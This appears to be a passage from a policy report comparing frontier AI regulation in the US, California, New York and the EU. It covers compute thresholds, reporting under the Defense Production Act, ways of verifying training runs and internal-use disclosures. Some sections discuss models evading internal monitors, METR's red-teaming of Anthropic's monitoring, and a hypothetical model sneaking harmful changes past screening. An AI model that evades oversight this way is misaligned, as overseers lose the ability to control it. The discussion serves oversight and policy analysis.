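Ball and Ramakrishnan would base coverage mostly on whether a company works at the frontier, rather than on whether its models are dangerous. (Ball joined the White House science office after co-writing the paper.) Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration.

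Proponents of regulating developers rather than individual models mainly argue that many of the risks don't come from any one model. A company might guard a valuable training method badly, and a foreign government might steal it. An employee might sabotage the systems that monitor internal use. Two models might be harmless separately but dangerous together, such as a highly capable agent that lacks secret biological knowledge and a weaker model that has it. A rule based on model size would miss these risks. They compare AI developers with banks, where a failure in the firm's processes can make a safe product risky overnight, and contrast them with drug makers, whose pills don't usually change after they leave the factory.

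Covering companies rather than models also avoids having to define a "new model". Developers constantly adjust models, combine them and attach tools to them. If a law requires a report for each new model, lawyers will argue over whether an update counts as one. A covered company could instead report at regular intervals on any major new abilities it had found, and report separately when it made a decision likely to increase risk, whether or not the result counted as a new model.

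A developer could try to avoid coverage by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan respond persuasively that banking and labour law already treat companies under common control as one, and that with so few firms at the frontier, such a split would be easy to spot. The FRONTIER Act counts affiliates to prevent this.

If many firms behind the frontier can eventually build a model that helps make a bioweapon, a test that covers only companies spending a billion dollars will miss most of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer to this problem, and argue only that the leading companies will still need rules of their own. At the assumed chip price, the biological threshold in the 2023 order applied to training runs costing around $139,000, so a spending threshold would have to be thousands of times lower than a billion dollars to reach the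 same developers.

A spending test is also hard to define. The sample clause applies to research whose express or foreseeable aim includes abilities comparable to or beyond "typical human cognition". A company that wanted to avoid coverage could dispute its aims more easily than a count of operations. The dispute would at least be about the company's whole budget, which changes more slowly than its models do.

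A law can use a model to identify which company to cover and then regulate that company's conduct. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this as a sensible intermediate step, and SB 53 already works roughly this way. Under SB 53, one training run over 10^26 operations makes a company a frontier developer, and some of the resulting duties concern its governance and staff. This looks like the better design for now, with a separate, low threshold for biology. Officials would keep an early, countable signal and could also ask about things that a count of operations wouldn't reveal.

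### The FRONTIER Act, the Kill Switch Act and the classified line

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to that combination. Any company that trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations must publish transparency reports and report serious incidents. Large developers must also publish a frontier AI framework, register with the Commerce Department and undergo a yearly audit. Very large developers must retain a licensed verifier. *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that roughly five companies would fall in the top tier.

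The spending tests respond to a gap in the June draft, which Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes as aimed at companies with over $500 million in annual revenue. A laboratory with rich investors but no customers could have trained frontier models without any obligations under that draft. The new bill only partly fixes this, though *Congress moves at tech pace* says it does so fully. Its lowest tier covers such a laboratory, but a large developer must meet both the revenue test and the spending test, so a company that spent $5 billion and sold nothing would never have to publish a framework or hire an auditor. Replacing "both" with "either" would close the gap, but it would also bring in companies with little revenue and less spending than the sponsors had in mind.

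The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), Ted Lieu's bill on shutdown capability, covers a model only if the computing used to develop it costs more than $100 million at prevailing US cloud prices. At $2 per chip-hour, that is about 7 × 10^25 operations, close to California's threshold. If the price halved, $100 million would buy 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so the threshold rises automatically as computing gets cheaper. The bill has no similar adjustment for better algorithms, but the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions every year, and nothing in the bill prevents an update from lowering the threshold.

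The bill covers an operator only if it offers the technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. If "technology" means a particular model, a new model wouldn't be covered until the year after it earned that much, and a model the developer kept for internal use wouldn't be covered at all. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the July breach at Hugging Face, which prompted the bill, involved an unreleased OpenAI model in an internal test. The bill could also cover a company that never trained a model, if it earned enough by selling a product that contains someone else's. Covering such a company makes sense for a duty to switch systems off, since the seller may control the switch, but it would make little sense for a duty to report on training.

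Executive Order 14409 covers models based on their cyber abilities rather than compute or company size. The order, as published in the Federal Register, directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber abilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting other officials. This approach would cover a small model that is very good at hacking, however its developer trained it, but not a model that was dangerous only in biology.

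A developer can calculate its own computing operations and revenue, but it can't tell whether its model crosses a classified threshold, even if it runs its own hacking tests. The order lets it ask the government for a determination while the model is under development, and has agencies share their assessments "as appropriate". Secrecy has some justification, since publishing the test would show attackers what the NSA considers dangerous and let developers train their models to score just below the threshold.

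Because the scheme is voluntary, a developer that guesses wrong about whether its model is covered breaks no law. The uncertainty may still cause problems. Americans for Responsible Innovation claimed in August that the administration was regularly preventing releases on "unspecified criteria". If Congress made duties depend on a threshold like this, developers would need a right to a prompt answer from the NSA, because otherwise they could be penalized for crossing a threshold they weren't allowed to know.

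## Reports on training runs and computing clusters

A developer usually knows months ahead that a model will cross a compute threshold. The Biden administration produced the most detailed plan so far for reporting this to a government. Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, required the Commerce Department to collect reports from two groups. Companies developing or planning to develop powerful models would report on their training runs, their security, who held the finished models and how the models performed in safety tests. Anyone who acquired, built or owned a very large computing cluster, meaning machines networked tightly enough to train one model together, would report its location and computing power. This second group would have included cloud companies that only rented out chips.

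A government department generally can't impose duties like these unless Congress has passed a law that allows it. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War.

### A wartime power to ask questions

The best-known part of the act lets the president make companies put government contracts ahead of other work. Section 705 separately lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", require reports, inspect a company's records, premises and property, and take sworn testimony. The information must be necessary or appropriate, in the president's judgement, for administering the act, and the section expressly allows studies of whether US industry can support the national defence.

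The government had mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of a single industry (Bullock, 2024, *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*). Each survey led to a long assessment. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs these surveys, did one on artificial intelligence in 1994. The 2023 order instead called for a survey of AI companies with no end date.

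Republicans objected almost at once. Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023) reports that Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called Biden's use of the act inconsistent because he had invoked it for AI but not to speed up environmental permits for semiconductor manufacturing. This criticism of his priorities doesn't bear on whether the order was lawful.

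State attorneys general argued that the act lets a president order the production of materials for military defence but not supervise the development of a new technology, according to the Utah Attorney General. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, said that earlier presidents had used the act for tangible shortages and production crises. A speaker from South Carolina told a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives that this use looked like "executive overreach and, quite frankly, illegal". The speaker said that the country was not at war and that any emergency AI posed would be permanent, so the new powers had no natural end.

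Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, thinks the order was legally sound. The act's definition of national defence includes homeland security, energy production, space and the protection of critical infrastructure, and the act doesn't require a survey to end. Presidents of both parties had also used the act for purposes far removed from arms production, such as getting natural gas to California during the energy crisis of 2000 and 2001. He grants that the unease predates the order. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush said that using section 705 in peacetime to collect data from companies would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of Americans who own and work in businesses.

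Bullock has the better case on the wording of the act. The attorneys general were mostly describing limits on the power to order production, and asking a company what it is doing is a much smaller step than telling it what to make. It is less clear that every answer would help to administer the act. BIS argued that military equipment, intelligence devices and security software would soon contain these models, so officials would need to know how many companies could build them, whether they were reliable, and whether an enemy could disable or steal them. That argument supports most of the questions BIS wanted to ask, but it only weakly supports a question whose main use would be to regulate AI in general.

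### The rule that BIS proposed

BIS set out its scheme in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, published in the Federal Register on 11 September 2024. The scheme would have applied to US citizens and permanent residents, to organisations formed under US law, including their foreign branches, and to anyone located in the United States. It could have covered universities as well as companies. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time.

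Conducting a training run above the order's compute threshold would have triggered a report, and so would acquiring or building a cluster above a set speed. Planning to do either within six months also counted. The definition of training covered fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer couldn't leave out the work that follows pre-training. It was less clear whether a developer had to add up separate runs on the same model.

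The notices were due on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, and each covered the next six months. Suppose a company planned to start a large run in September. It would have to mention the run in its April notice, which could be a short email. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 calendar days to answer them. If its answers were incomplete, it would have 14 days to complete them. If BIS wanted something clarified, the company would have seven days to respond and could ask for more time. BIS could have had a fairly full account by the end of June, more than two months before the run began.

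The fixed dates, though, meant that a company could finish a training run before it had to report it. If a company decided on 20 April to start a 58-day run on 50,000 chips immediately, the run would end on 17 June, but the notice wouldn't be due until 15 July. Few companies can find that many idle chips at a few days' notice, but one that already owns them could move them from serving customers to training.

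A company with nothing more to report had to confirm this in each of the next seven quarters. If it reported a run in April 2025 and planned no others, its last confirmation would have been due in January 2027. BIS would therefore have learned fairly soon if a company that had trained one frontier model started training another.

BIS's questions had to cover four subjects. The first was current and planned training, including physical and digital protections against tampering. The second was who owned the model's weights, who possessed them and how they were protected. Weights are the model's parameters, which a thief would need to copy in order to run it. Ownership and possession can differ, for example when a cloud company stores a developer's model. The third subject was the results of red-team tests and what the company had done about them, and the fourth was other information on safety,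 reliability or national security.

The list in the draft rule was only a minimum, since BIS could ask about other subjects too. It would have needed to, because the list covered only models and the order also required cluster owners to report location and computing power. BIS also proposed a better definition of a cluster, dropping the order's condition that the machines be in a single data centre. This would have made it harder to avoid reporting by spreading closely linked machines over adjoining buildings.

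### A pilot survey and a round of comments

BIS tested its questions before proposing the rule. On 26 January 2024 it sent a mandatory survey to companies that it had identified as developing or planning such models. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reported the start of the scheme three days later. *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024) calls the survey a pilot. Companies that had answered it in full would then have had to report only changes. The act generally bars officials from publishing the answers, so outsiders can't judge their quality or tell whether BIS learned anything that the companies hadn't already shared voluntarily.

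The developers who commented on the proposal accepted the basic idea. According to Bullock, Anthropic asked to report twice a year instead of four times, and requested more time to answer questions, some changes to the definitions, and secure handling of the data. OpenAI wanted BIS to collect only "standardized" information relevant to national security and to use it solely to ensure that safe, reliable and effective AI remained available.

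Anthropic's request for fewer reports would have given BIS less information about planned runs. When quarterly notices look six months ahead, a run planned well in advance appears in two notices before it starts, so officials can see whether the plan has changed. It would appear in only one half-yearly notice. BIS could also wait up to six months, rather than three, to learn of a run that a company decided on at short notice. The standard questions that OpenAI requested would let officials compare companies, but a fixed list could not ask about a danger that nobody had thought of when BIS wrote it.

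Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, opposed the rule outright. It argued that the act is an emergency statute that the government shouldn't use in ordinary times for purposes unrelated to defence production. Bullock expected that only a covered developer could sue, and none seemed inclined to.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, thought the rule didn't go far enough. Chaudhry (2024) wrote on its behalf in *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* that a company's first report should cover all its relevant work and safeguards to date, not just the latest quarter. He also asked BIS to require notice within one week when a model showed an unexpected dangerous ability, because one could be discovered just after a quarterly report. His other main proposal was a registry of large collections of AI chips, which officials could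 compare with the reports.

### What remains of the scheme

Bullock predicted that some version of the rule would take effect unless the next administration changed course. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and BIS never issued a final rule. No federal rule has required developers to report their training runs since then.

The revocation cancelled the instruction to survey AI companies, but the power to survey them comes from section 705 of the act. While that section is in force, this president or a later one could send out much the same survey again without a vote in Congress. Most of the act was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Section 705 isn't among the few permanent sections listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense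 Production Act* (2025).

Congress appears to have briefly extended the Defense Production Act. A draft stopgap bill from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included an extension, and Trump signed the stopgap law on 2 September. The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* reports that he used the act on 22 October. Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026) notes that other authorities in the stopgap law last until 11 December 2026. If the same date applies to the Defense Production Act, Congress has one week left to extend it again. A pending bill, H.R. 7688, would renew the act until September 2031. A House committee approved the bill by 41 votes to 0 in April, but it lapses if the present Congress doesn't pass it. Its emergency conditions would apply to the power to put government contracts first.

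### Notice in Europe, and notice before training

The EU's two-week deadline starts when a model crosses the compute threshold or the provider learns that it will. The company that decided on 20 April to start a large run, knowing that it would cross the threshold, would have to notify the Commission by 4 May. Under the American proposal, it could have waited until July.

The European notice has a narrower purpose, however, which is mainly to settle whether the model belongs in the systemic-risk class. It isn't a regular account of the company's plans, and a company that merely owns a large cluster doesn't have to file one. It is also debatable when a provider "knows", since a budget, a signed contract for chips and the first day of training could be months apart. The Act's recital on early reservation of chips suggests that a provider should usually know before training starts. An event-based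 notice seems better for early warning, and a regular report for comparing companies, so a new federal law could sensibly require both.

Some researchers want developers to need approval for large training runs, rather than only having to report them in advance. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how this could happen in stages. At first, companies would only tell the government about planned runs. Later, they would submit a safety case, which is a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like those required for nuclear power plants. It would describe the model's expected capabilities, how the company would protect the weights, and which tests it would run. Outside assessors could respond to it. Eventually, a regulator might have to approve each run, as regulators do for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments.

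Belfield argues that this wouldn't add much work, because companies already plan such runs carefully and each can manage only one or two a year. He is probably right about the paperwork, but a safety case written before training has to rely on a forecast of the model's abilities, and forecasts based on compute are rough. A company can say with some confidence how it will protect the weights and when it will stop to test, but it can't be nearly as sure that the model won't be able to help with a cyberattack. A pre-training document would therefore be more useful as a set of commitments about security, testing and stopping than as a proof of safety. Mandatory approval would also turn reporting into licensing, which would bring delays.

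### Checking a declared run

The 2024 proposal relied on companies to answer truthfully. Bullock notes that they would have faced civil and criminal penalties for not complying, but the draft rule contained no plan for inspections, even though section 705 allows them. A regulator that wanted to check a declaration could begin with some arithmetic:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

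Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other.

Suppose a developer declares a run of 8 × 10^25 operations, which is under a threshold of 10^26. The regulator learns that the run used 50,000 chips for 60 days, or about 5.18 × 10^6 seconds. Assume that each chip can do at most 10^15 operations a second and achieved 40% of that. The estimate is then:

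50,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (5.18 × 10^6) ≈ 1.04 × 10^26

That is 30% more than the developer declared and over the threshold, but it doesn't prove that the developer lied. If utilisation was only 31%, the declaration was correct, and if it was 50%, the true figure was about 1.3 × 10^26. An estimate like this would expose a company that declared a tenth of its real compute, but it is too imprecise to settle a close case.

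Training logs could settle whether the company's declared figure or the regulator's estimate is right, because they record how many tokens the model processed and how long each step took. If the model has 1 trillion active parameters, the declared figure corresponds to about 13 trillion tokens and the regulator's estimate to about 17 trillion. Since the company writes its own logs, an official would want to compare them with copies of the model saved during the run, or have the company repeat a short stretch of training and see whether the result matches.

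Officials also need to check the number of chips. Chaudhry would have chipmakers report large purchases and the identity of the buyers, and have data centres report the types and numbers of chips they hold. Developers would report which hardware they used for each run. If a developer declared 50,000 chips and the sales records showed 120,000, officials would know to ask about the other 70,000.

Electricity meters, which the developer doesn't control, provide a rough check on the number of chips it declares for a training run. If each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts (an assumed figure), 50,000 chips draw 70 megawatts and use about 100 gigawatt-hours over 60 days. A bill for twice that amount would mean that more chips were running on the site than the developer had declared for the run, though the extra chips might have been used for something legitimate,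 such as answering customers' questions.

Cloud companies record who rented which chips and for how long. These records are valuable because they come from a company other than the developer, but they do not cover a developer that trains in its own data centre. Export controls may improve the records somewhat. A BIS rule in effect since 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips going to data centres that provide more than a set amount of remote computing to companies headquartered in China, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). To comply, someone has to find out where a data centre's large customers are based and how much computing they use. A regulator of training runs would want much the same information about American customers.

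Belfield suggests a check that wouldn't reveal what a chip is computing. An auditor would send a cryptographic challenge, a small puzzle, to randomly chosen chips. A chip that didn't respond in time might be busy with an undeclared run, and inspectors could then visit to see whether anyone had tampered with it. Because the challenge shows only that a chip is occupied, it would work best in a data centre where the operator had already accounted for all the legitimate work.

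### Runs that the checks would miss

Reinforcement learning makes training even harder to distinguish from serving customers, because the model spends much of its time producing answers in both cases. A developer that wanted to hide such training could mix the two on the same chips. Power use would hardly change, and a cloud bill wouldn't show the difference. Officials would need logs of what the chips were doing, or an employee willing to tell them.

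A company could also stay below the size at which a cluster has to be reported. The 2024 proposal set that threshold at 10^20 operations a second, or 100,000 of the chips in the example. A cluster of that size would need about 12 days at full speed to pass 10^26 operations, or about 29 days at 40%. The 50,000 chips in the example are only half that number and could still pass 10^26 operations in about two months. An official who relied only on cluster reports wouldn't know about them. The developer would separately have to report the training run, but the official would learn of it this way only if the developer complied.

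A training run is harder to trace when it is split between data centres. A developer can train for a month in one, then move the saved weights to another, perhaps in a different country, and continue there. Each operator sees only its own part. To add the parts together, a regulator needs to know that they belong to the same model, and foreign operators may not be willing to share their records. Chaudhry warns that buyers can also resell chips until nobody can trace them, so he wants chips that can confirm their own location and use. Chips already in use might lack these features, and a regulator would still have to trust that the owners of chips with them hadn't disabled them.

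None of these checks would catch someone who steals a finished model, downloads one, or adapts one with very little compute. Belfield's proposals assume that the most capable models will keep needing huge, conspicuous data centres. He says the case for his proposals would be much weaker if algorithms improved a great deal or developers learned to train well across scattered sites.

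## Reports on safety tests and on internal use

Records of a training run show how much computation went into a model, but not what the model can do or what the company uses it for. To learn that, officials depend mostly on documents that developers write. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a frontier AI framework and a transparency report, and to send the state's Office of Emergency Services (OES) a confidential summary of the risks from internal use.

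### California's three documents

A frontier AI framework describes a large developer's general methods. The law, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12*, lists ten subjects the framework must address. They include how the company decides that an ability has become dangerous, what it does then, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. The framework must also address the risks from internal use, including that a model gets around the controls on it. The company must review its framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

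SB 53 also requires the company to follow its own framework. If the company commits to a certain test in the framework, it must legally run that test, even though the law never mentions it.

The transparency report covers one model, and the developer must publish it by the time it releases the model or a substantially modified version. Every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers can put all of this in a system card.

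Developers don't need to publish a transparency report for a model they use only internally. The state learns about such a model mainly from the confidential summary, which covers "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use". Large developers send this summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set and communicate to OES in writing. The legislature considered requiring more openness, but according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, amendments removed the internal-use assessments from the public documents, made them confidential, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

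Three months is a long time at the current pace of development. A model could go from its first internal use to its announcement between two summaries, as Mythos Preview's six weeks or more inside Anthropic suggest. (Developers must report critical safety incidents separately and much faster.)

Companies may redact the published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years, but this section of the law doesn't require them to send the full text to OES. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

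### The European report and the other states

In the EU, developers can voluntarily sign a Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that complying with the Code creates a presumption of conformity with the Act. Signatories give the Commission's AI Office their framework and, by the time a model goes on the European market, a model report on its risks and safeguards. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) quotes a measure requiring the report to also describe the model's past and expected use, including its use in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models.

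The Code is stricter than SB 53 about what a developer must do after a bad test result. A signatory must judge whether the risk is acceptable, using risk tiers linked to the model's abilities and a margin for uncertainty. If the risk isn't acceptable, the signatory must restrict the model or hold it back. SB 53 has no such rule, though a Californian developer could bind itself by promising this in its framework. But the European public may see less, because the Code calls for a published summary only where one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

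New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law. According to Charnock and colleagues, it requires a framework that addresses internal use and confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from that use. The Illinois law also requires transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

| Document | Content | Recipient | Timing | Maximum penalty |
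| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California framework | Approach to ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards and internal use | Public | Yearly review; 30 days to publish a material change | $1 million per violation |
| California transparency report | Basic facts about the model; from large developers, also summaries of risk assessments | Public | By release | $1 million per violation |
| California internal-use summary | Assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | OES | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | $1 million per violation |
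| EU model report | The model's use, risks and safeguards | AI Office | By the time the model goes on the EU market | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| New York framework | Similar to California's, including internal use | Public | From January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations, as the governor announced at signing |
| New York internal-use summary | Risk from internal use | State office, in confidence | Quarterly, from January 2027 | As for the framework |

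For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum European fine would be $600 million. According to the National Law Review, private parties can't sue under California's law.

### What to report about internal models

Charnock and colleagues criticize both SB 53 and the Code for not specifying what a developer should disclose about the models it uses internally. They propose questions in four categories: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. Their proposal covers any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as writing training code or evaluating other models, even if customers can use the same model. This scope seems sensible, because selling a model doesn't make its work on the next model safer.

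Questions about capabilities cover how an internal model differs from the public ones, how it scores on tests of research and coding skill, and what share of the company's internal computing goes to it. The answers would let outsiders see a jump in ability before release. They could also alert rivals to a coming product, and rivals who saw the company shift computing towards internal research might do the same. Charnock and colleagues suggest telling regulators first and the public after a short delay.

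In a report on internal use, a developer would list the tasks it gives its models and how long the models work without a person steering them. It would also give the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews. An official can use this information to estimate how far an accident might spread before anyone noticed. The company risks exposing its working methods, and it also risks criticism if people review very little.

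Disclosing safety mitigations lets outsiders look for flaws in them. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. But a detailed description of a monitor could help a thief or a misbehaving model evade it, so Charnock and colleagues propose that companies publish only general accounts and send the details to regulators or trusted evaluators over secure channels.

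Governance covers who may use the internal models, which uses the company prohibits, and what it plans to do when a model behaves worryingly. Outsiders could use this information to judge whether a few insiders could misuse a powerful system unchecked. Companies may avoid examining their own practices closely so that they have nothing embarrassing to disclose. Keeping reports confidential only partly solves this problem, because the regulator can still act on bad news.

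If companies won't answer every question, Charnock and colleagues would start with four: which worrying behaviours the company watches for and how it would respond, how the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public models, what safeguards are in place, and how much of the training process people review. They would require a new report every 90 days, or sooner if a company's internal use changed significantly.

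Here is an invented entry on human review that would tell an official almost nothing:

> Our models help staff with a range of engineering tasks. Appropriate human oversight is in place. We assessed the risk that a model could evade oversight and judged it to be low.

An entry on the same subject could instead read:

> From July to September, our newest internal model made 40,000 changes to training code. Staff read 3,200 of them (8%) before they took effect, and a second model screened the rest. In a trial, we planted 200 harmful changes, and the screening model missed 28. The internal model worked for at most nine hours at a time without human steering.

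An official could use the second entry to estimate how many harmful changes would go undetected. Suppose the model had slipped 50 into that quarter's work. About 46 would be among the 92% of changes that nobody read, and if the screening model missed 14% of those, as in the trial, about six would get through. The real number could be higher, because a capable model might hide its changes better than the testers did. The official could ask the company about this and compare the figures with the next quarter's. Yet either entry could arguably satisfy SB 53, which requires only a summary of the company's assessment.

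### How a company can comply and reveal little

SB 53 doesn't define an adequate assessment, prescribe test methods, or prohibit the release of a model that fails the developer's own tests, as Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) points out. The developer therefore decides what to test, how thoroughly to test it, what counts as a dangerous score, and how much of the result to include in the summary.

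A simple case shows how much the choice of method matters. Suppose a model breaks into a practice network in 2% of attempts, and the framework treats a success rate of 10% as dangerous. With one attempt per network, the developer can truthfully report a score well under its threshold. With 50 independent attempts per network, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%

If the developer wrote in its summary only that the model was "below the threshold", readers could not tell which of these methods it had used. The ban on misleading statements might apply if the developer had run both tests and mentioned only the first, but a developer that never ran the second would have no result to conceal.

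A law that enforces a company's own promises also gives the company a reason to make them vague, because it can more easily defend itself against a claim that it broke a vague promise. In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards against deceptive and similar behaviour in models with high cybersecurity risk, and the group said that the company didn't appear to have put them in place. OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" but replied that the group had misread it and that the safeguards were necessary only in narrower circumstances.

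Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness but think developers have little incentive to mislead, because critics and regulators could later use a written record against them. This argument is more convincing for published documents, which thousands of people can compare with what they see, than for a confidential summary that only a few officials read.

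The law passed partly because its requirements were modest. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding state proposals failed, while bills that mirrored existing industry practice became law. Opinion has since shifted toward stricter rules. In August 2026 OpenAI said SB 53 should go further, a year after lobbying against it, though an expert told Fortune (2026) that tougher rules might also hold back OpenAI's competitors. Varona's *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (2026) reports that on 18 November California published recommendations for new legislation, including safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers. The legislature hasn't enacted them.

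### What researchers found in the published documents

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) examines whether companies tell readers what they change in their frameworks. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven developers. For each material change, Zhu checked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

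The eight revisions that came with an account contained 392 material changes. The accounts didn't mention 118 of these (30%). For another 134 (34%), they identified the commitment or its general type but not what had happened to it. Zhu's headline figure of 64% combines the two groups. It excludes xAI, which published no account of any of its four revisions. Counting xAI's 88 changes as unannounced would raise the figure to 71%.

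Three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Companies failed to clearly identify 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. For example, Google DeepMind's framework once set a danger threshold at a substantial acceleration of AI research, such as a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate. The new version referred only to acceleration from "historical rates", but the company described its capability levels as "sharpened" in the announcement.

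The new laws don't seem to have helped with this so far. The combined rate was 60% for the three revisions published before SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and 67% for the five after it, though eight revisions are far too few to show cause and effect. The companies weren't necessarily breaking the law, because SB 53 requires them to justify a change but not to list what changed. The EU Code requires a changelog that explains how and why a framework changed, but a company can also satisfy this in general terms. Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and its direction, which would take little work and make the yearly revisions much easier to check.

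The 64% figure is somewhat uncertain. Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of coding and the reliability checks, including on Anthropic's own documents, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. The coders often disagreed about whether an account had announced a change fully or only partly. Two other Claude models agreed with Zhu in 94% of a sample about whether the account had mentioned the change at all, so the lower figure of 30% is more reliable.

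*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) set out 65 weighted criteria for comparing twelve developers' frameworks. Regulators could use these criteria to find gaps. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as the legal deadlines approached. But the frameworks still had "weak teeth", because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear rules about who makes decisions.

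A model's system card can also leave out the product built around the model. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes a survey of 30 AI agents, which are models connected to tools to carry out tasks. The researchers judged that 13 of the agents had frontier levels of autonomy, and the developers of only four of those disclosed any safety evaluation of the agent itself. SB 53's transparency report is about the model, so a developer might comply without reporting how the model behaves with those tools.

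There is some evidence of outright non-compliance in Europe with a different requirement, the AI Act's rule that developers publish summaries of their training data. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found 39 summaries in the week that enforcement began and tentatively concluded that another 20 models should have had one. If that is right, about a third of the required summaries were missing, even though a data summary is easier to produce than a risk assessment.

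All of these studies concern public documents, and researchers can't assess the confidential summaries that OES receives. Nobody has yet shown that any of the disclosures make models safer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) said it was too early to assess the new laws' effects in detail.

### The compelled-speech objection

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them, and it protects companies too. Elon Musk's company xAI has used it to challenge another Californian law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. The company sued at the end of 2025 and also claims that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets (Sokhansanj, 2026, *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*). In April 2026, xAI also challenged Colorado's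 AI Act on constitutional grounds, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

The outcome of such a case depends heavily on which test the court applies. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three:

- Under strict scrutiny, the usual test for laws that dictate what someone says, the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Few laws survive.
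- The *Central Hudson* test applies to commercial speech, such as advertising. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
- The *Zauderer* test applies to required disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial. They need only be reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome, so most survive.

On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013 while the case continues. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people compare products. xAI argued that the state's real aim was to root out bias in training data, but Bernal found nothing in the law that required companies to discuss bias. But he chose the *Central Hudson* test over the more lenient one and warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" later. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI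 Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of the ruling.

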